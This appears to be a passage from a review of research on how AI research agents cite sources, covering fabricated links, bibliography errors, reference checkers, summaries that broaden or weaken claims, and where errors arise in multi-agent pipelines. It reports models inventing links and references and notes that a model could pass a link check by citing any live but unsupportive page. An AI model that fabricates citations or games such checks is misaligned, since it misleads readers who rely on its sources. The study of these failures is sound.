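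Across the two deep research agents, 10.7% of links were judged fabricated, compared with 4.8% across the eight search-augmented models. But Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini's links. OpenAI's agent had a smaller share of fabricated links than most of the search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't confirm this.

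The difference is even larger when counted per report, because Gemini's agent gave more links. Its reports averaged 113 links, about 15 of which the test classified as fabricated. Reports from OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links, with one or two classified as fabricated.

Rao and colleagues report 53,090 links in total, but the counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger number probably includes links from some of the 13 other systems in the benchmark, which they left out of the analysis. They also used answers that the benchmark's creators had collected by mid-2025, so some pages may have disappeared after an answer was written but before its links were checked. This would make the agents look worse at choosing live pages than they were.

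In a second test, three newer search-augmented models answered questions from a set of 2,177 written by experts in 32 fields, and returned 168,021 links. Dead links made up 9.4% of the total for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1's rate rises to 10.4% if its 15,273 Reddit links are excluded, which the researchers counted as working after spot checks. Across the models, rates ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate in medicine was 17.4%.

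This larger test is weaker evidence about how often models invent links, because Rao and colleagues took these links from the search records that the companies' software returns, not from the text the models wrote. A dead link in a search record is more likely to come from an outdated index, or from a website that blocked the check, than from a model inventing it.

### What the archive test gets wrong

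To separate fabricated links from stale ones, Rao and colleagues first request each page automatically. They count a link as dead if the server doesn't respond or returns an error other than 403, which often means that the site is blocking automated visitors. They then look up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. They judge the link stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and fabricated if it holds none.

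Rao and colleagues describe the resulting rates as "conservative lower bounds", but the test can also overcount fabricated links because the Wayback Machine doesn't save every page. If a small clinic published a page about drug X and took it down a year later, and the archive never saved it, the test counts a link to that page as fabricated. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this error in a footnote, but they list it among their reasons for thinking the rates are too low.

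Its possible size follows from the published numbers. Let f be the measured share of fabricated links, s the measured share of stale links, and a the share of vanished real pages that the archive has saved. The measured stale links are then only a fraction a of all the links to vanished pages, whose true share is s / a. The test has wrongly added the unsaved ones to f, so:

corrected share of fabricated links = f − s × (1 − a) / a

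If the archive has saved 80% of the vanished pages, the rate of fabricated links falls from 3.5% to about 1.9% for OpenAI's agent and from 13.3% to 12.0% for Gemini's. If it has saved only 65%, unsaved pages could account for all of the OpenAI agent's fabricated links, while Gemini's rate would still be above 10%. The share it actually saved is unknown. Gemini's rate is therefore high even after allowing for unsaved pages, but the evidence that OpenAI's agent invented any links is weak.

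Failed connections can inflate the count too. Rao and colleagues used an ordinary browser to reopen a sample of unclear links from their second test. About half of the 65 that had failed to connect belonged to working sites. The main test would have counted all 65 as dead, and any without an archived copy as fabricated.

Other errors make the count too low. An invented address on a publisher's site may return the same 403 code as a real one, and the test doesn't count links with that code as dead. In the browser sample, 99.7% of these links passed as "not dead", but for most of them the browser only reached another blocking page, which shows that the publisher's site works but not that the article exists. An invented address can also match an archived copy by accident, for instance if the site once sent every unknown address to its home page.

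The zero in the table for the four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models should also be treated with caution. These models had about 110 dead links between them, and the archive had no copy of any. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models fabricated every one. But a faulty lookup would give the same result, for example if extra tracking text in the links kept them from matching the archive's records. With errors in both directions, the rates are better read as rough estimates than as lower bounds.

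### Giving the model a link checker

Rao and colleagues also built a small program, urlhealth, that runs a similar check while a model is writing. They gave it to three models for 435 of the expert questions, and the models could test their links, replace the bad ones and test again.

| Model | Dead before | Dead after, as reported | Stale plus fabricated after, from the detailed results | Unclear after |
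|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The reported rate of dead links fell below 1% for all three models after the repair. For GPT-5.1, however, the reported 0.6% seems to include only stale links. Another 1.8% of its links were probably fabricated, and counting them reduces the improvement from the reported 26-fold to about sevenfold. The checker also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, usually because a site blocked it. In the browser sample, about 11% of such links were actually dead, so the true rates after the repair are probably a few per cent.

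That is still a large improvement for a program of 83 lines, but it depends on the model using the tool sensibly. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker and then proposed the same bad links again, in one case for 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were dead. The experiment measured only whether links opened, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with any live page on the subject, even one that doesn't support the sentence.

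### Why a working link proves little

A link checker accepts any page that the server returns with a success code. Some sites send that code with a message that the page doesn't exist, and others redirect to their home page, so the link passes even though the cited article is missing.

PubMed, the main free index of medical papers, gives each paper a number called a PMID. Most plausible numbers belong to some paper, so a link built from a wrong PMID will usually open a genuine record of an unrelated study, which makes the error harder to notice. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 37.28% of the references had a wrong PMID, far more than the 7.13% that were fabricated. Rao and colleagues cite an early case from 2023, in which ChatGPT invented five medical papers and gave them the PMIDs of other work.

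Links to well-known websites can also be fabricated. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested surgical information from nine AI systems and found that some invented web addresses at the Mayo Clinic and other respected institutions. Five systems, including Grok 4 and two Perplexity modes, invented no references, but 34% of the older Grok 3's references were fabricated.

The simplest extra check is to compare the title on the page with the title in the reference. This catches a wrong PMID, but not a page that fails to support the claim.

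### Errors in bibliography entries

Many researchers ask an AI model for a BibTeX entry, a record that stores a reference's authors, title, year and other details in separate fields. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were given each paper's title and one or two author names, and could search the web.

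The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. The most common error was a missing field (10.1%), such as an issue number, while 1.8% of the fields had invented values and 1.0% had values from a different paper. Of the 1,372 entries with errors, 895 had one or two, and 14 clearly described another paper. Wrong details are therefore much more common than wrong papers when the user already knows which paper to cite.

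The scoring was lenient about authors because it compared only the first author's surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all surnames to match, accuracy for the author field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. About a quarter of the entries that failed the stricter test differed only in how a name was written.

Accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy on page numbers fell from 93.2% for famous papers to 41.4% for recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they can search, which fits Niimi's results.

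Slow indexing probably matters too. GPT-5's training data ended in 2024, so it included no papers from 2025 or 2026, yet the model's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026. Search engines and databases had had less time to record the newest work. Gemini still got 83.4% of the fields right for recent papers, so better searching can close much of the gap.

Copying a reference's record from a database works better than asking a model to write it. Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a tool that fetches records from publishers' and library databases, and had each model revise its bibliography entries against the fetched records. The share of error-free entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

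This result somewhat overstates how well the tool would work in practice. The tool looked up each paper by the web address or identifier in the test's records, which a user with only a title wouldn't have. The researchers had also used clibib to compile many of the correct answers. In a more realistic version, GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier themselves before calling the tool. Their share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but they introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been right.

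### What reference checkers catch and miss

Other programs check a finished reference list by searching for each entry in scholarly databases. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five of these programs on three documents with 104 references in total. They had checked the references by hand, confirming 71 and finding problems in the other 33, from wrong identifiers to works they couldn't verify.

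| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the good references. The checkers often misread references in PDF files, and a real paper that is missing from their databases looks the same as an invented one.

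Badalova and Mayr chose documents in which nearly a third of the references had problems. False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where faulty references are likely to be rarer. If 20 of 1,000 references were faulty, RefChecker would catch about 19 of them at the rates in the table, but it would also flag about 500 of the 980 good ones, so only about one warning in 27 would be right. The test was small and these rates could change a lot with other documents, but a user would still have many warnings to check by hand.

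Tests with artificial errors can make a checker look better than it is. According to Rao and colleagues, CiteAudit reports that its system, in which several AI agents verify references, had 97% accuracy on fake references generated for the study and 90% on real cases. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes it caught with the share of its warnings that were right, fell from 96% on the generated fakes to 33% on the real cases.

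A person checking the warnings can start with the author, year and venue. Rao and Callison-Burch found that these fields tend to be wrong together when a model describes the wrong paper. If all three match the database record, the reference very probably points to the right paper, and any remaining errors are likely to be small, such as a wrong page number.

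## Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can match the database record in every field and still point to a paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it. For example, a doctor who follows such a citation for a drug finds a real trial, but the trial didn't find the result that the agent's report attributes to it.

### Six ways to misuse a source

The table gives an invented example of each of six errors.

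| Error | Wording in the source | Sentence that cites it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent claim | Nothing about sleep | Drug X improves sleep. |
| Wrong number | "fell by 9 points" | Drug X lowered pressure by 9%. |
| Dropped qualification | "may lower pressure at the highest dose" | Drug X lowers pressure. |
| Widened population | "in women aged 60 to 75" | Drug X works in adults. |
| Correlation told as cause | "patients taking drug X had fewer strokes" | Drug X prevents strokes. |
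| Secondary source | A review that mentions the result of trial A | Trial A found a fall of 8 points. |

Human authors misuse sources too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives two examples from a 1985 study of medical journals. One article stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but the sources it cited didn't mention the syndrome. Another referred to 42 patients, but its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Researchers in this field would call the first a major error and the second a minor one.

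Many researchers consider it an error to cite a secondary source, such as a review, for another paper's result, partly because the reader doesn't find the claim in its original form and partly because reviews often misreport the papers they cite. An automatic check of the claim-citation pair will normally pass such a citation, because the review does contain the result.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

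When a sentence drops a qualification or widens the population studied, the change is easy to miss because the rest stays close to the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models make such changes. They had ten models summarise 200 abstracts from leading journals, and some of those models also summarised 100 full medical articles. They compared the conclusions of 4,900 summaries with those of the original texts.

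They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- stated a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the sample
- recommended an action

According to one abstract, the drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and claimed that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

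The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion when the abstract had none. Peters and Chin-Yee tested these models in March 2025 with a plain request for a summary. They also tested four of them with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
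| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, so a model could broaden only the other 80. Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of them in response to the plain request. No model narrowed more than five conclusions. The instruction to avoid inaccuracies led every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet to broaden more conclusions.

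These counts include both serious and trivial changes. DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery changed "was associated" with less cancer to "is associated", which counts as an overgeneralisation but would mislead few readers. ChatGPT-4o made a more serious change when summarising a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. It changed the abstract's finding that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes to a claim that each healthy choice "lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns a correlation into a causal claim. They didn't assess whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions, since a summary should reflect its source either way.

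They also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. When an outcome is common, comparing odds makes a difference look larger than comparing proportions does. In the test with medical abstracts, for example, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries had generalised conclusions, compared with 20 of the abstracts. That is about three times as many, but the odds are more than seven times as high.

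Peters and Chin-Yee's data only partly support their conclusion that newer models tended to do worse. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo, one of the older models, added 30 generalised conclusions to the 20 already in the abstracts. Of the newer models, ChatGPT-4o added 45 and Llama 3.3 added 69, but DeepSeek added 26 and ChatGPT-4.5 added 21. Every Claude model stayed fairly close to the originals.

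### Later evidence, in both directions

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on current models. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest later evidence. It tested whether models preserve the certainty of a sentence when they rewrite it. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from X-ray reports. They also rewrote the findings as newspaper text and simplified the X-ray reports for patients. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite was more certain, without knowing which was which.

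Paraphrasing a scientific finding changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64.0% of cases, depending on the model. Rewriting it as news did so in 44.3% to 75.3%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The changes accumulated in the X-ray reports, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An agent that takes notes on a paper, condenses them and then drafts from them also rewrites the same finding several times.

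The percentages depend on a difficult judgment, on which the human annotators agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25), so many of the changes are ones that some readers wouldn't notice. The judge model was closer to the annotators' average verdict than a typical annotator was, so the overall direction is more trustworthy than the verdict on any single sentence.

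The two studies had conflicting results for a common remedy, removing randomness by having the model always choose the most likely word. In Peters and Chin-Yee's data, this reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that it increased the distortion in every model. They measured something slightly different, but the advice to reduce randomness now looks doubtful. Instructions to preserve certainty helped in their test but did not solve the problem.

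A possible cause is that models overrate the credibility of sweeping statements. *Generics in science communication* compared how models, laypeople and experts rated scientific conclusions, and the models gave the highest ratings.

The most recent evidence suggests that at least one model makes the opposite error and weakens claims too much. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer-science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, often by writing that the results did not establish them. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%. When asked only to polish the paragraph, no model added unsupported doubts.

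Liao and colleagues also tested a task closer to what an agent does with its notes than revising a paper for reviewers. The models wrote paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results, and the prompt didn't mention review. GPT-6 Astra still included at least one doubt or restriction with no basis in the sheet in every discussion paragraph. Two PhD students compared the model's revisions with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant.

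Adding doubt that a source doesn't express is as unfaithful as leaving out doubt that it does. If a trial of drug X reports a clear benefit in older patients and an agent writes that the trial "could not establish" one, the citation doesn't support the sentence.

Any summary leaves something out. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose that AI literature tools report how much they removed and how easily a reader can recover it. If a sentence about drug X omits the dose, a link to the exact passage would let a doctor find it in seconds, whereas a link to a 20-page paper might not.

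### Citation recall and citation precision

Most tests of citations use some version of two measures from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Citation recall measures how much of the text the citations fully support, and citation precision measures how many of the citations contribute to that support.

Let s be a sentence and C the set of passages cited for it. The recall of s is 1 if C contains at least one passage and the passages in C, read together, support the whole sentence. Otherwise it is 0. Then:

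citation recall = sum of the recall of all sentences ÷ number of sentences

A citation c is irrelevant if two things are true: c alone doesn't support s, and the other passages in C still support s without it. The precision of c is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. Then:

citation precision = sum of the precision of all citations ÷ number of citations

Here is a five-sentence paragraph about drug X. Papers A, B and C report trials A, B and C respectively, and for simplicity each paper counts as one passage.

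| Sentence | Cited papers | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A found a fall of 8 points. | A | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Patients take the drug once a day. | none | 0 | none |
| Trial B found a fall of 7 points and no serious side effects. | B, which doesn't mention side effects | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Trial C found almost no effect. | C; D, a review with the same result; E, a paper on the drug's chemistry | 1 | 2 of 3 |
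| Trial A lasted 12 weeks and trial C lasted 24. | A and C | 1 | 2 of 2 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Five of the seven citations are precise, so citation precision is about 71%.

The review, paper D, is redundant but still relevant, because it supports the sentence by itself. Gao and colleagues deliberately allow this redundancy, since human authors often cite several sources for an important claim. Paper E adds no support, so it lowers precision. In the last sentence, the two papers support the claim only together, so both count.

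Paper B gets no credit although it supports half of its sentence. If the agent had split that sentence in two and cited B for each half, recall would rise to 4/6, or 67%, and precision to 6/8, or 75%, even though the paragraph would make the same claims. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for partial support. A citation that supports part of a sentence can even count as irrelevant if the other citations support the whole sentence.

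They automated the check with a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. The model's labels matched those of human annotators 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% of the time for precision.

In 2023 tests, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on one set of factual questions when it wrote its answers using five retrieved passages. When it instead answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, its answers were almost as accurate, but citation recall fell to 26.7%.

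Neither measure shows whether the answer is useful. An agent that copied a passage word for word and cited it would score almost perfectly on both, even if the passage covered only a small part of the question.

### Fourteen models with working links

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models on the open web. They gave each model the same kind of search agent, so their results don't describe the companies' own deep research products. The questions came from two existing benchmarks for search agents. Software extracted each claim and its citation from the finished reports and downloaded the cited page. A judge model then checked whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim.

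| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Three open-weight models | 80.8% to 100.0% | 60.6% to 68.7% | 24.4% to 51.4% |

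For all 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the share of claims those pages supported ranged from 39% to 77%. This share measures faithfulness, because the judge compared each claim only with the cited page, though Onweller and colleagues call it factual accuracy.

A reader who checks that a few links lead to sensible pages will learn little about whether the claims have support. GPT-5.4, for example, had the best links of the commercial models but the third-lowest share of supported claims. Newer versions have replaced these models, and their rates may be different.

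Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but each model probably answered 30, or possibly a multiple of 30. The share of questions that each model answered with valid citations is always a multiple of one thirtieth. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, succeeded on 83.3%, which is 25 out of 30 but doesn't match any whole number out of 130.

### How strict was the judge?

Several rules in this test make the share of supported claims look lower than a human reader might find it.

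The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it or didn't contain it, or if the verdict was uncertain. A reader would look into an uncertain case. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions, but don't report how often its decisions matched the reviewers' or how many failures were uncertain cases.

The judge may also have been shown too little of each page. When it assessed relevance, it received at most 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the same limit applied when it checked support. If it did, the judge would have received little more than the abstract and introduction of a scientific paper, and would have marked many correct claims from the results as unsupported.

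The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph on drug X opens with two sentences of general background and ends with a trial result and a citation. The software would pair the trial with all three sentences, and the trial would probably fail to support the first two. An agent that cites once per paragraph would therefore do worse than one that cites after every sentence, even if both wrote the same text. This may partly explain why the models that produced the most citations tended to have lower support, which Onweller and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of combining many sources.

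Finally, the judge compared a sentence with each of its sources separately, whereas Gao and colleagues combine the sources. In the earlier five-sentence paragraph, the uncited sentence would be checked against paper B, which the next sentence cites, and would fail. The sentence about the length of the two trials would fail twice, because neither paper covers both trials. Only three of the paragraph's eight sentence-source pairs would pass, giving it a score of 38%, compared with a citation recall of 60% and a citation precision of 71%.

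However, the judge could have missed some unsupported claims. It passed claims that were "supported or consistent" with the page, and a claim can be consistent with a page that doesn't contain it.

Other estimates for the best 2025 systems are slightly higher than the 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Tay, drawing on several studies, estimated that the sources supported around 80% of cited claims in the best deep research tools, and DeepTRACE measured 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode. It seems safe to conclude that even good agents from that period attached a substantial share of their citations to claims the sources didn't support, but the exact share for any one model could change a lot under different rules.

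### Does more searching reduce support?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two models could make, from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers conclude that too much information makes it harder for models to report facts accurately.

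The average drop, reported as about 42%, is in percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 61.9 points and Claude's by 22.1, an average of 42.0. Relative to their original rates, the drops were 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude.

They don't report how many pairs each result includes, but the smallest possible number can be calculated from the rounded percentages. A result of 80.0%, for example, needs at least five pairs, four of them supported. The table shows this minimum for the two ends of the test, with the 95% interval it would give.

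| Model | Tool calls | Supported | Smallest possible number of pairs | 95% interval with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 52% to 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 11% to 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 80.0% | 5 | 38% to 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 150 | 57.9% | 19 | 36% to 77% |

The true numbers may be larger, which would make the intervals narrower. But the intervals treat every pair as independent, and pairs from the same report often share a source or a writing style. Allowing for this would make the intervals wider.

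GPT-5.4's decline is large enough to stand out even with so few pairs, but Claude's isn't, because its two intervals overlap almost completely. Claude's results in between fall fairly steadily, from 74.4% at 10 calls to 61.2% at 50, so the decline may well be real, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish its size.

GPT-5.4's decline was also uneven. Support fell from 78.6% to 45.9% between 2 and 10 calls and from 37.2% to 16.7% between 100 and 150, but by less than 10 points between 10 and 100. If too much information were the main cause, the decline would probably be more gradual.

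The set of questions or reports also seems to matter. In the main test, 54.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were supported, which is lower than at any depth in this test.

The decline has other possible explanations. An agent that can make only two calls has few pages to draw on, and it may write a short answer that stays close to them. With 150 calls, it may write long paragraphs with one citation at the end, and the software would then attach that citation to many sentences it was not meant to support. It may also cite longer documents, where the supporting text is less likely to fall within the part given to the judge. To separate these explanations, researchers could fix the report's length and number of citations, vary only the number of searches, and publish the count of pairs.

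Limiting an agent's searches to improve its citations would be a mistake for now. An agent that makes only two search calls will miss most of the trials of drug X, even if it faithfully describes the ones it finds.

### OpenScholar, a system built for scholarly citation

Asai and colleagues' paper on OpenScholar appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, as Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced. Ai2 is a research institute that helped build the system.

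Its 250-word passages make faithfulness easier to check because a person can compare a sentence with a passage in a minute, and a judge model can read the whole passage. Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages for the same reason, and contrasted this with commercial systems that cite entire web pages.

To test OpenScholar, its developers collected 3,000 questions and 250 long answers by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience, according to the University of Washington. OpenScholar did better than every system it was compared with, including GPT-4o and two Meta models, in automatic scoring of accuracy, writing quality and relevance. Sixteen scientists also compared its answers with those of human experts and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time.

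This preference is weak evidence that the system's citations support its claims. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that the answers from two versions of the system averaged 706 and 1,447 words, while the human answers averaged 424. A longer answer can cover more of the subject, and the scientists may have preferred it for that reason. They could also have preferred an answer without noticing that one of its citations didn't support the sentence it was attached to.

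The comparison also used models that were already old when the paper appeared in *Nature*. It shows that a small system designed for scholarly citation could beat a much larger general model from 2024, but not how the small system would compare with a current agent.

### How often human authors misreport their sources

Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies that compared statements in medical publications with the sources cited for them. The studies covered about 32,000 citations from 1984 to 2022. On average, 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, where the source seriously fails to match the claim, affected 8.0% of citations, and minor errors affected 7.8%. Secondary sources accounted for 5.3% of citations in the studies that counted them.

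The rate has not improved in four decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis of 28 studies by the same researchers, found a much higher rate of 25.4%, but most of the difference comes from a change in the calculation. Many studies report only how many references they checked, and authors cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. The new analysis adjusts for this, which increases the number of citations and lowers the error rate. When Baethge and Jergas applied the same method to the original 28 studies, they got 17.0%.

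Error rates also vary widely between studies. A new study of the same kind could find an error rate anywhere from an estimated 5% to 46%.

Onweller and colleagues found 23% to 61% of the commercial models' pairs unsupported, which is higher than the rates in the human studies, but the two sets of numbers measure different things. In the human studies, people judged whether an author had misrepresented a source. Often two people checked independently, and their agreement was good in the studies that measured it. Onweller and colleagues counted a pair as a failure whenever the judge was uncertain, and they included sentences to which the agent had not directly attached a citation.

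The human and agent texts also differ. Most of the human citations came from peer-reviewed, edited research articles, and the studies rarely examined review articles. The agents' reports were unedited answers to general questions, and they cited web pages. A fairer comparison would use people's first drafts, which probably contain more errors than the published versions.

The comparison favours the agents on secondary sources. Many of the human studies count citing one as an error, while a judge model accepts a web page that repeats someone else's finding.

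The scoring alone could easily explain the gap between human authors at 17% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 23%, even before any correction for the judge's mistakes. GPT-5 Mini's 61% is much harder to explain that way, although the scoring rules probably account for some of it. A reliable comparison of agents with human authors would require the same people to check citations in agents' reports and in human reviews of the same topics, without knowing which were written by agents.

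## Where in the agent's workflow the errors begin

Checking a finished report can reveal that a source doesn't support a claim, but not which step introduced the error. Many literature synthesis agents are systems of several smaller agents, each a language model with its own instructions and input. Searchers condense the pages that a search returns, researchers write notes from the condensed pages, and an orchestrator divides up the question and assembles the report from the notes. This division can improve the result. In tests described in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the full system scored better than a version in which one researcher handled the whole report. But information can disappear whenever one agent hands its work to another, as in this invented example:

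| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Paper on trial A | At the highest dose, drug X lowered systolic pressure by 9 points in women aged 60 to 75. |
| Searcher | Drug X lowered systolic pressure by 9 points in women aged 60 to 75. [A] |
| Researcher | Drug X lowered systolic pressure by 9 points in older patients. [A] |
| Orchestrator | Drug X lowers systolic pressure by 9 points in older patients. |

The searcher dropped the dose, the researcher turned women into patients, and the orchestrator left out the citation.

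The orchestrator can also leave out part of the user's request when it instructs a sub-agent. A doctor might ask about drug X in older patients, and the orchestrator might tell a sub-agent only to find trials of drug X. In at least 29 of 292 builds in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build software, the orchestrator failed to pass on a detail that a sub-agent needed.

### Tracing an error to one agent

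Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find the agent that introduced an error. They judge each agent only against its own input, so an agent that accurately repeats a false note has made no mistake. For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) works through these steps:

1. Find every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't support all of it, the error is a hallucination.
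2. Remove the passages that have no citation. If the rest don't support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. Identify the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is an uncited output.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the agent made no mistake.

The table gives a case of each error from the systems they tested.

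| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | A researcher invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including the commands to type, and cited the real manual. |
| Uncited input reliance | An orchestrator described how to see which data a financial model relies on, using a note that gave no source. |
| Uncited output | A note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders. The orchestrator paraphrased the note and dropped the citation. |
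| Insufficient citations | A researcher wrote that an investment by PwC was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, but cited only a press release that doesn't give the percentage. |

To trace an error in a finished report, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence that its citations don't fully support and first check whether the orchestrator made an error. If it did, they attribute the problem to it and stop. If it didn't, they follow the supporting passages to the agents that wrote them and repeat the check, until they find an error or reach an original web page.

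One report stated that the US Space Force planned to put its tracking data on objects near the Moon into shared databases, and cited real articles for the claim. The error began in a search summary, which included the plan even though none of the pages behind it mentioned one. The researcher repeated the summary faithfully in its notes, and the orchestrator then summarised those notes accurately.

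### Results for three open systems

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to NVIDIA's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard in May 2026. Each system answered 20 questions, and the researchers sampled 110 to 200 outputs from most of the agents.

| Measure | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in snippets copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
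| Errors in summaries of one page | none written | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Errors in summaries of several search results | 62.0% | none written | none written |
| Errors in researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Errors in draft chapters by a separate reporter agent | none written | 61.6% | none written |
| Errors by the orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
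| Final errors that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

The agents were most reliable when they worked from a single page, and combining several pages is much riskier. Single-page work scored better partly because of how the test works. A snippet copied word for word will nearly always agree with its page, and a summary of one page can't have the wrong citation because it has only one possible source. Still, MS-Agent's searcher made an error in only about one of 110 summaries, which suggests that condensing one page is fairly safe.

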